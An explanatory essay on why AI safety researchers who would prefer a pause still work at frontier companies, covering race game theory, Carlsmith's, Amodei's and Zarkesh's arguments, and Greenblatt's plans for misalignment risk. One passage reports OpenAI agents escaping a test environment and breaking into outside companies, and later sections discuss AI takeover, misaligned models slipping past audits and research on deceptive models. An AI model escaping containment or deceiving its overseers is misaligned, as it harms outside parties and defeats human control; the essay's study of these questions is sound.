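# AI safety research during a race: how researchers who would prefer a pause justify their work

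## The dilemma and how it arose

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier AI, a term for both the most capable general AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A large part of the field works on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. A system is misaligned when they don't match. These researchers worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to correct or switch off such a system if it were misaligned.

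Many researchers who take the risks of frontier AI seriously think that companies should stop developing it, or slow down a great deal, until someone knows how to make it safe. They also expect the companies to carry on, and believe they can do useful safety work in the meantime. Some of them do this work as employees of the companies they would like to see stop.

These three beliefs are consistent. A person can think a war should end, expect it to continue, and treat the wounded. The discomfort comes from how any two of the beliefs bear on the third.

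A safety researcher may think that a pause would be best but that none is coming. She usually wants a pause because she thinks safety work needs more time than the competition allows. If she is right, her work in the time left will probably fall short. If she does that work at a frontier company, she may also be advancing the development she wants to stop, since safer models are easier to sell and a respected safety team makes the company look careful. Both problems make it harder to believe that her work is useful on balance.

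If a researcher is confident that a pause would be best and that her work is valuable, the most doubtful part of her justification is her forecast that a pause won't happen. Companies need people with her skills, and governments sometimes listen to them, so she has a little influence over whether a pause happens. If all the researchers in her position decide that a pause is hopeless and return to work, their forecast will come true partly because they made it.

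A researcher who expects no pause and finds her work useful may gradually stop believing that a pause would be best. Safety methods may keep up with the models, making a pause seem unnecessary. Or they may fall behind, but by then her salary, colleagues and career give her an incentive to think they could keep up. She would probably find it hard to tell whether she had changed her mind for good reasons or because the new view was more comfortable.

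Much also depends on the kind of pause. In a unilateral pause, one actor halts or deliberately slows frontier development. In a coordinated pause, several do so together and check on each other. A conditional pause, which can be unilateral or coordinated, takes effect only when a stated event occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. Someone can consistently oppose a unilateral pause and support a coordinated one. People who believe no pause will happen mostly mean a coordinated pause, since any single company could stop tomorrow if its leaders chose to.

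In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguished safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, from capability restraint, the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. He added risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint covers everything from one company's policy to a treaty, and it helps mainly by giving researchers more time for safety progress. A researcher who expects little restraint therefore expects to have less time, which is a reason to hurry but also a reason to doubt that hurrying will be enough.

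### Why each company expects the others to continue

In a race, each developer keeps going partly because it expects the others to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied a standard model from game theory to this situation. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's figure first.

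| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing, since it would then have the frontier to itself. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in both cases. B faces the same figures, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. An enforceable agreement that penalizes racing would secure that outcome. Any penalty of more than one point makes slowing the better choice for each company, and both have a reason to accept it if it also binds the other.

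Now suppose that B's managers think the danger is imaginary. They believe slowing costs money and brings no benefit, so they value mutual racing at 3 and mutual slowing at only 2. A's best reply to a racing B is still to race, but an agreement to slow down is no longer possible because B would lose by signing it. Unless someone with power over B, most obviously a government, forces it to slow down, A must choose between racing beside B and dropping out. If A is safety-minded and chooses to race, its justification depends on the world being safer with A near the front than with A gone. A company seeking only commercial advantage would also prefer racing to dropping out, by the same 1 to 0 in the table, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

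The prisoner's dilemma may make things look worse than they are, however. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* offers a different model with two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first and 60% if your rival does, but the eventual risk falls to 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. If your rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning can easily not be worth that. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and a surviving world on your own terms has a value of 1. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and going slow together is worth 0.9 times the value you place on a shared outcome. Slowing is therefore the better reply to slowing if you value the shared outcome at more than about 0.56.

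Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, everyone going slowly or everyone rushing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. If both governments think it obvious that the other will defect, both will rush, and each will think that events proved it right. Carlsmith did not claim that real incentives favour slowing down. He noted that players can have false beliefs, and that an actor who dismisses alignment risk may rush whatever others do and not want a general slowdown. Company B, with its sceptical managers, is such an actor, and neither model includes a way to persuade it.

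Carlsmith also distinguished two things a cautious company can do alone. It can "burn a lead", which means spending its lead on safety without falling behind, but this lasts only for the months or years until a competitor catches up. It can also drop out, which means slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. The remaining companies are then as dangerous as before, except to the extent that the company that left keeps publishing safety research they can use.

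The players in these models are companies and countries. A researcher controls little beyond her own labour and what she says in public, so the models explain why she expects her employer to continue but don't settle whether she should stay.

### How the question arose

People who feared advanced AI have been founding companies to build it for more than a decade. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a stated concern for safety. Dario Amodei left it with a few colleagues in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading companies, as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* noted. The reasoning was that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful people leading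 its development. Critics replied that Anthropic had added another competitor to the field.

For some years few people in AI safety argued openly for slowing down. In late 2022 the researcher Katja Grace argued for at least considering it, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She used "slowing" to cover both measures aimed at delay and rules requiring safety before particular developments go ahead.

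The idea of a pause reached the public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, the letter received over 33,000 signatures. No major laboratory paused. In September 2023 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a debate on pausing. The contributors mostly shared the same fears about AI but disagreed about nearly everything else. Some wanted a halt as soon as possible, some wanted a conditional pause later, and others thought a pause would backfire.

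The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, changed course more sharply than any other. For most of its existence it did technical research, much of it mathematical, on how to make advanced AI reliable. In January 2024 it announced that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would prioritise policy and public communication, aiming for an international halt. It has kept that position. In November 2026 MIRI's Aaron Scher said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* that superintelligence built with current methods and current understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". MIRI still believes that a pause would be best, but it has in effect given up the belief that useful technical work can continue in the meantime.

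Others left their employers one at a time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies by June 2025 over grave concerns about the technology. More left in February 2026, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported departures from both Anthropic and OpenAI in a single week.

Over the following months the companies themselves began to ask for the means to slow down. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. Axios described this as the first explicit call by a frontier company for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, staff across the industry published *Pacing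 the Frontier* (2026). They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier development, but they did not ask anyone to pause now. The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a slightly higher figure and noted that senior executives were among them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

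By September, company leaders saw a choice between slowing down and falling behind, or pressing ahead and losing control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% but called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The two colleagues held much the same view of the danger but drew opposite conclusions about where to work.

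Concern grew further in November, after METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported what four of its researchers had found during eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described a small group whose warnings had become much more urgent within weeks, but whose premises many people still dispute.

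### How common the view is

There appears to be no good survey of AI safety researchers on whether frontier development should pause. Several surveys cover AI researchers in general, but that population is much larger and quite different. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that many skilled machine-learning specialists had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, so their answers are a poor guide to what people who work on safety full-time think.

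In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 35% wanted slower development, about 35% wanted faster development and 27% were content with the current pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Three times as many chose "much faster" (15.6%) as chose "much slower". A team at University College London later asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. The answers suggested that existential risk was not their chief concern, the team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Respondents to the same survey who thought human-level general AI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, Tech Brew (2025) reported.

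The most recent figures come from the publication Cybernews, which surveyed 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% said frontier development should slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% would keep the current pace. Together, 54.9% favoured some kind of restraint, but only about sixteen people wanted a halt. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of nine or ten points on the 54.9% figure. More respondents named human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years (37.9%) than named misalignment (20.4%), so some of those who want a slowdown probably want it for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI.

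The limited evidence about safety researchers in particular shows disagreement. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some participants listed advocacy of an unhelpful pause among the AI safety movement's mistakes, and some listed support for the leading companies, which they thought had fed the race. A post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, observes that many researchers worry about the race but continue to advance it. It points out that earlier surveys recorded beliefs, and proposes one that would ask researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns. Such a survey would reveal much more about the dilemma than another poll on the ideal pace of development.

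The best-known evidence of opinion inside the companies comes from journalism. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said they felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

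The report shows that some staff at both companies accept the argument for stopping. It gives no count, and two dozen people is a small number compared with a workforce of thousands, especially when a reporter is looking for those who are worried. Neither company had decided to stop. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that OpenAI had released new models on 17 and 23 November, the second one the day before the story appeared.

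The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are the closest thing to a count of researchers who would prefer a pause, but they show only that many people at frontier companies want a coordinated slowdown to be possible and do not think their employer can manage one alone. It is not known how many of them would choose a pause today.

Among researchers who do hold all three beliefs, some work inside the race because they think the models are coming regardless and someone should be trying to make them safe. Others think the honest course is to stop and say so publicly, in the hope of making a pause more likely. A third option is to continue for now but promise to stop if certain conditions are met. Companies have usually been the ones to make such promises, but the May 2026 proposal would have individual researchers pledge to stop work together once enough of their colleagues had agreed to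 do the same.

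## The case for doing safety research inside the race

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder where he had studied the risks of advanced AI for about seven years, and joined Anthropic. His new job was to help write the document that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should behave. His long essay explaining the move is one of the fullest defences of working at a frontier company by someone who thinks a sensible world would not let such companies carry on. It gives his own views, not Anthropic's, and large parts of it could have come from one of the company's critics.

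### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future in the double digits, in percentage terms. He thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He also thought that everyone who chooses to work there should face this possibility.

He did not think that Anthropic or any other company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, by which he meant one that would reduce the risk of catastrophic misalignment to a level that a prudent and coordinated civilization would accept. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, and doing so made him more pessimistic. The plan was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that people could control superintelligent systems without first making large and rapid advances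 in understanding them. Otherwise, researchers would need weaker AI systems to make those advances, under great commercial and political pressure, in a field where nobody can learn from the worst failures by trial and error.

He took the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI seriously but did not think they currently justified the risk. He thought even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence built today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that five years of safety work would cut this to 10%. A 40-year-old who waits lowers her risk of being killed by superintelligence by ten percentage points, while her chance of dying from something else in those five years is perhaps one or two percent. An 85-year-old hoping for a cure might reasonably choose differently, but few people are in that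 position.

Carlsmith thought the only viable kind of justification remaining was that somebody else may build superintelligence anyway. He saw a clear solution in principle, which was for governments and companies to use capability restraint to ensure that nobody builds it until people understand far better how to do so safely. He thought a wiser and better-coordinated world would forbid every company now trying to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, from doing so.

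Carlsmith doesn't think the case for a general ban implies that Anthropic should shut down alone, or that people who care about safety should refuse to work there. A ban would stop every developer at once. If only Anthropic stopped, the others would remain, and some of them say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does. Carlsmith does think a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that the company would do so.

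The prediction that others will build superintelligence anyway isn't enough to justify this work, because it shows at most that leaving would not remove the danger. Someone who simply wanted to be part of the action could make the same prediction, and Carlsmith gave that as an example of a bad justification. A good justification also needs the premise that things go better with this participant than without. The participant can be the company or the individual researcher, and people who defend working at Anthropic often don't distinguish between them.

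### A good company and a good job

One claim is that the world is better off with a safety-minded company at the frontier. The other is that a particular researcher does good by working there, whether or not the company itself does good.

Carlsmith accepted both, with different degrees of confidence. His first-pass view was that Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, meaning on average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. When he imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he felt worse about the version without it. He added that this thought experiment can mislead unless you also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since many of them might be doing safety work at non-profits, in government or at other companies. He was less sure of his answer than he wanted to be.

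But he also said that his decision did not turn on it. He knew people doing safety work at institutions that he thought much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he still believed that their work was good. He felt the same about some of the safety researchers at Anthropic, naming Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez. (Whether it is *permissible* to do good work for a harmful institution is a separate question, on which he had an intuition but not a full argument.)

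He reasoned that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is already doing. If the employer does harm, she probably adds to it, but the effects of her own work can outweigh this. Suppose, for example, that a company of 5,000 people does 1,000 units of harm, and an average employee is responsible for an equal share, 0.2 units. A safety researcher whose own work does 0.5 units of good would still do 0.3 units of net good. If the company instead did 1,000 units of good, she would do 0.7 units.

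Now suppose she could do 0.6 units of good at a non-profit. She should work for the good company but not for the harmful one. If her best alternative were worth only 0.1, she should take the job at either company. So the company's overall effect matters most to researchers who have good options elsewhere, and many of the people these companies hire probably do. Carlsmith thought that if he left Anthropic, it would most likely be because he could do better work somewhere else.

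The calculation assumes that a safety researcher strengthens her company about as much as anyone else does. She might strengthen it more if safer models sell better, or less if her work gives the company reasons to delay them.

Carlsmith applied a similar test to his own job and found a serious objection. On a common view, most of the existential risk from misalignment comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions. Building a system that follows an instruction not to take over the world is much harder than writing the instruction. If that is right, a better-written constitution does little to reduce the main danger. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this objection but thought the work was worth trying, partly because powerful AI systems will need guidance on difficult questions even if they do follow instructions. He had also written about frontier development from the outside for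 years and expected to learn a great deal by seeing it firsthand. A researcher can accept his whole argument about the race and still decide that a particular job isn't worth taking.

### What a frontier company is well placed to do

Carlsmith based his case for Anthropic on things that frontier companies are unusually able to do and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do. A company can follow good safety practices and press the rest of the industry to adopt them. It can do alignment research on the most capable models and publish the results, study and publicize examples of models behaving in alarming ways, and, at the right time, turn a large amount of AI labour over to alignment research. It can also argue for the right kinds of regulation and pause, use its detailed understanding of the technical situation to inform the public and governments, and raise the alarm when things look bad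 enough.

An outside group could do some of this, but it would usually have worse access to the newest models, and people would take its warnings less seriously. A company that calls its own product dangerous appears to be speaking against its commercial interest, which makes the warning more credible. Many people now assume that a company's warnings are advertising, which reduces this advantage.

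Carlsmith then qualified the list in a footnote, saying he was wary of any story in which Anthropic does these things at a significant cost to its business, especially a crippling one. This qualification is important because the actions differ so much in cost. Publishing alignment research and supporting mild regulation are fairly cheap, but refusing to release a finished model is expensive, and leaving the race would be ruinous. If the greatest danger comes late, when the models are most powerful and most profitable, the most important actions will also be the ones a company is least likely to take. Carlsmith's case is strongest if much of the benefit comes from the cheaper actions.

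He also considered the view that people worried about AI should focus on capability restraint and work from outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist it. He agreed that restraint was extremely important but thought it would be a mistake to rely on it alone, since somebody has to do the research that a pause would allow time for. He added that several items on his list, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, would make restraint more likely.

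Carlsmith had less to say against the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers. Concentrating them in one company encourages groupthink, makes people reluctant to criticize that company, and leaves the field badly exposed if that company goes wrong. He accepted that he was making the problem slightly worse, but he thought Anthropic was the best place for his project and saw some value in having many like-minded colleagues.

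### Hubinger's statement

Ten months later, in a public reply to Jacob Coxon in September 2026, Hubinger, one of the two researchers Carlsmith had named, put the risk of extinction above 10%. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so, The Next Web reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

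Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, concedes Carlsmith's first step. His concession deserves more weight than the percentage beside it, because he is in a good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan. As The Next Web noted, a personal probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and many serious researchers would give a much lower one. Hubinger is also an insider telling the public about the danger, which Carlsmith hoped frontier companies would allow and encourage.

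Hubinger described the problem but did not spell out why he stays. The difference between Carlsmith's two claims suggests one reason Hubinger and Coxon could agree about the danger and act differently. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general ability. Someone in that job mainly adds to what the company is already doing, so if he decides that the company is doing harm, he has little good of his own to weigh against it. An alignment researcher can weigh her safety work against that harm. This can't be the whole explanation, because Coxon left the industry altogether when he might have asked to move to a safety team. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, and that criticism applies to Hubinger's job as well as his own.

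### The case for a safety-minded company at the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives Anthropic's own account of why it exists. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models, so a company that made good choices could lower the risk from its own models and from everyone else's. He calls this process a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy safety methods once Anthropic has published them, and they feel pressure to match practices that attract talented staff. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the whole industry.

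Amodei's most concrete example was recruitment. He said he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. He wrote that after a few people do this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for one company to change others without an agreement. But the evidence for it is Amodei's recollection, and he has an obvious interest in believing it.

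Amodei reached the same conclusion about Anthropic as Carlsmith, but from different premises. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He does want the industry to slow down. But someone who shares his premises doesn't face Carlsmith's dilemma, since on those premises working at Anthropic is part of a good project. A researcher who agrees with Carlsmith that no company has an adequate plan can't justify joining Anthropic by relying on Amodei's confidence that powerful AI can be built safely.

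Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, attacked that confidence in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than American companies' lead over Chinese ones. If he is right, a careful company can't make superintelligence safe by getting ahead and using its lead well. Being at the frontier would then be useful mainly for influencing other companies and governments.

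Amodei acknowledged that while a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, its lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices. He thinks even the best current practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. He also pointed out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agreed in a footnote that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. That concession fits poorly with an earlier comment attributed to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place".

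Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's draft AI bill, included the comment in a list of the company's actions that seemed to contradict its warnings. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list also included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research with AI, and the removal of unilateral commitments to slow or stop from Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. That published policy sets out which safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions. Anthropic had supported a Californian safety law, delayed a powerful model called Mythos, supported limits on chip exports and refused to sell to companies based in China. Both lists are mostly accurate as far as anyone has shown, but they don't settle the matter, because a company that is racing hard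 and sometimes makes sacrifices for its principles would do the things on both.

The newest evidence in Anthropic's favour is also ambiguous. In November 2026 the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Yet METR had estimated that the company was developing AI roughly twice as fast as before. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped all capabilities work for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it once made in 92. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* added that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will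 decide when to resume. It conceded that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

### Zarkesh's letter

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the belief behind this case, that the world needs Anthropic to stay ahead, is itself part of the danger. Shaya Zarkesh was not a safety researcher. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research tools. He left about three months before the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Hundreds of conversations with people outside the company strengthened his doubts.

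Zarkesh granted that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its employees are unusually altruistic, but he thought the trouble starts with these good intentions. People who believe their company will do more good than its competitors have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to give up a safety principle that might slow it down. He wrote that the company first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to consider it desirable to progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. Each change made sense to people who thought it would be worse for somebody else to lead.

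He believed that Anthropic had significantly sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers better models to learn from through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He did not estimate how much slower the race would have been without Anthropic, which would be hard to do.

Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead. In his letter, Zarkesh argued that this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because the better their intentions are, the weaker its excuse for racing. He noticed the same pressure in himself. As other companies came to share more of Anthropic's worries, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that work he had been proud of had made the world worse.

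A bias like this can be decisive when companies are trying to slow down together. Take Carlsmith's stag hunt again, with its extinction risks of 50% if you win, 60% if your rival wins and 10% if you both hold back. Suppose that a surviving world is worth 1 to you if you win, 0.8 if you share the outcome and 0.5 if your rival wins, and that when both of you rush, each has an even chance of being first. The last three values are invented. Your expected results are then:

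| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| **You rush** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Holding back is the better choice if you think your rival is more than about 41% likely to do the same. If you put the chance at 50%, holding back is worth 0.46 and rushing about 0.43. If years of distrust have lowered your estimate to 30%, holding back is worth about 0.36 and rushing about 0.40, so rushing is the better choice.

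Zarkesh thought this was already happening. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies normally guard closely. He saw this as an act of good faith that could help the companies agree on a shared measure for limiting the pace of development. He admitted that the measure was only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI might favour it because it suited OpenAI. But every measure will have faults and will suit some companies better than others. He worried that Anthropic would always find a reasonable objection and be unable to tell whether it was objecting out of concern for safety or a wish to stay ahead. He also complained that Amodei's essay was dismissive of OpenAI's disclosure, and said that it is hard to lead people by example once you have alienated them, according to EconoTimes' *Former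 Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

Other reporting suggests that the attitude he described is common at Anthropic. The Week's *Anthropic* quoted a former employee who told the Washington Post that many staff think it "responsible" for the company to gain more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. But this evidence comes from only two former employees, and people who leave a company are more likely than those who stay to think badly of its culture.

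### How much damage the letter does

The best reply is that a convenient belief can also be true. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. In IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Zarkesh himself accepted that there were historical reasons to distrust OpenAI and recalled being frightened by how carelessly it seemed to treat some risks, although he now thinks he was too cynical about Sam Altman. Even if OpenAI's leaders are more trustworthy than Anthropic's staff suppose, some other developers have said that they will not slow down for anyone. Carlsmith's argument depends only on such developers existing, whether or not OpenAI is one of them.

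Anthropic can also point to Amodei's public proposals that companies and democratic governments govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. A company that had ruled out cooperation would be unlikely to propose this. Anthropic will face a harder test when it has to accept a particular mechanism that reduces its lead. It could answer some of Zarkesh's criticism now by publishing figures comparable to OpenAI's.

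The letter still seriously weakens the claim that a safety-minded company at the frontier is good for the world. Carlsmith and Amodei both weigh the benefits of Anthropic's influence against the harm of speeding up the race. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier does further harm by making it a worse partner in the agreements that could slow everyone down. This objection weakens the argument that Anthropic must be *ahead* more than the argument that it does useful things from somewhere near the front, which Zarkesh partly endorsed. He gave Anthropic much credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, and thought it was now in an extraordinary position to do good if it would question some of its beliefs.

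The claim that one researcher's work at Anthropic can be good still mostly holds. Zarkesh's jobs made Claude more capable, so his regrets about them are weak evidence about the work of someone who studies how models deceive their users. In the earlier calculation, the estimated value of an average employee's work falls by 0.4 units if the company does 1,000 units of harm rather than 1,000 units of good. That would be enough to change the answer for a researcher who has a good alternative or whose project is of doubtful value, but not for someone doing important work that she could do nowhere else.

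It may be hard for her to know which of these she is. Carlsmith hoped that if he came to see joining Anthropic as a mistake, he would admit it and leave. Zarkesh was questioning the company's effect on the world while he worked there, but wrote that he didn't fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until after he left.

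## How to divide human and AI labour when no pause is expected

A researcher who decides to work inside the race has to choose between trying to make a pause more likely and trying to reduce the danger if none comes. If she picks technical research, she must also decide how much of it to hand to AI systems, which are fast and cheap but may have the faults she is studying. Both choices depend on how much time she thinks is left.

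### Plans for different amounts of time

Nobody knows how much time there will be, so *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations and what to do in each. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that might be misaligned. The situations differ in political will, meaning how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept for safety. More political will allows more lead time for safety work before competitors catch up.

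Plan A requires strong international cooperation. Developers would have about ten years for safety work and would move slowly, under close control, through the period when AI overtakes people. Ten years is long enough to try a research programme, find that it fails and start another. (The AI Futures Project has its own Plan A, the subject of *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which is a separate proposal.)

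In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for a concentrated safety effort. Researchers could still run large projects, but they would probably have to commit to their main approach near the start.

In Plan C, the leading developer spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment and aims for a quick handoff, in which AI systems take over the work from people. Greenblatt expected such a handoff to be rough and improvised. In Plan D, the company as a whole does little, but a small team inside it with limited computing power tries to reduce the worst risks, get useful research out of the models and prepare for a handoff that might be safe. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying to reduce the risks, and the best use of effort is to increase political will.

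A few months allow time for the kind of repeated repair Anthropic has described on its alignment blog. Staff audit a model several times during development, using many methods at once. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the last part of training and try again. They stop when the model appears well aligned, or when they keep failing in the same way and have to explain why the problem seems intractable.

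This plan requires training to produce a good model fairly often, but it doesn't require a full theory of alignment. Suppose the audits catch 80% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, about 17% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 90% of attempts do, the figure rises to about 64%. Trying again doesn't improve these figures, because each new attempt has the same chance of producing a misaligned model that passes.

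Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, an average increase of 17 percentage points per step. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that political will matters a great deal. He still concluded that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, because he also considered how likely each situation was. For example, if Plan A had a one in twenty chance of happening, halving its 7% risk would lower the total risk by less than a fifth of a percentage point. His conclusion gives a large role to the staff and leaders of AI companies, who control the people and computers that Plans C and D would need.

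*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* proposes looking instead for the path to success that depends on the fewest conditions. It cites a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who considered four scenarios and preferred one they called "Off Switch and Halt". This test counts against Plan C, which requires the leading company to care about safety, be willing to spend its lead, keep that lead long enough to use it, and have AI systems that are both able and honest enough to help. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold only 24% of the time. But counting conditions isn't enough either, because a halt that needed only two, with chances of 90% and 10%, would succeed 9% of the time.

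### Technical work or a pause

The choice between technical work and advocacy is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a coordinated pause, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a pause and 40% without one. The total risk is

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 40% = 1% + 36% = 37%.

Technical work that cuts the no-pause risk from 40% to 39% lowers the total risk from 37% to 36.1%. The total falls by 0.9 points because the reduction applies only if there is no pause, which has a 90% chance. Each percentage point added to the chance of a pause lowers the total by 0.3 points, because a pause cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. Advocates would therefore have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 13% to do as much good as the technical work.

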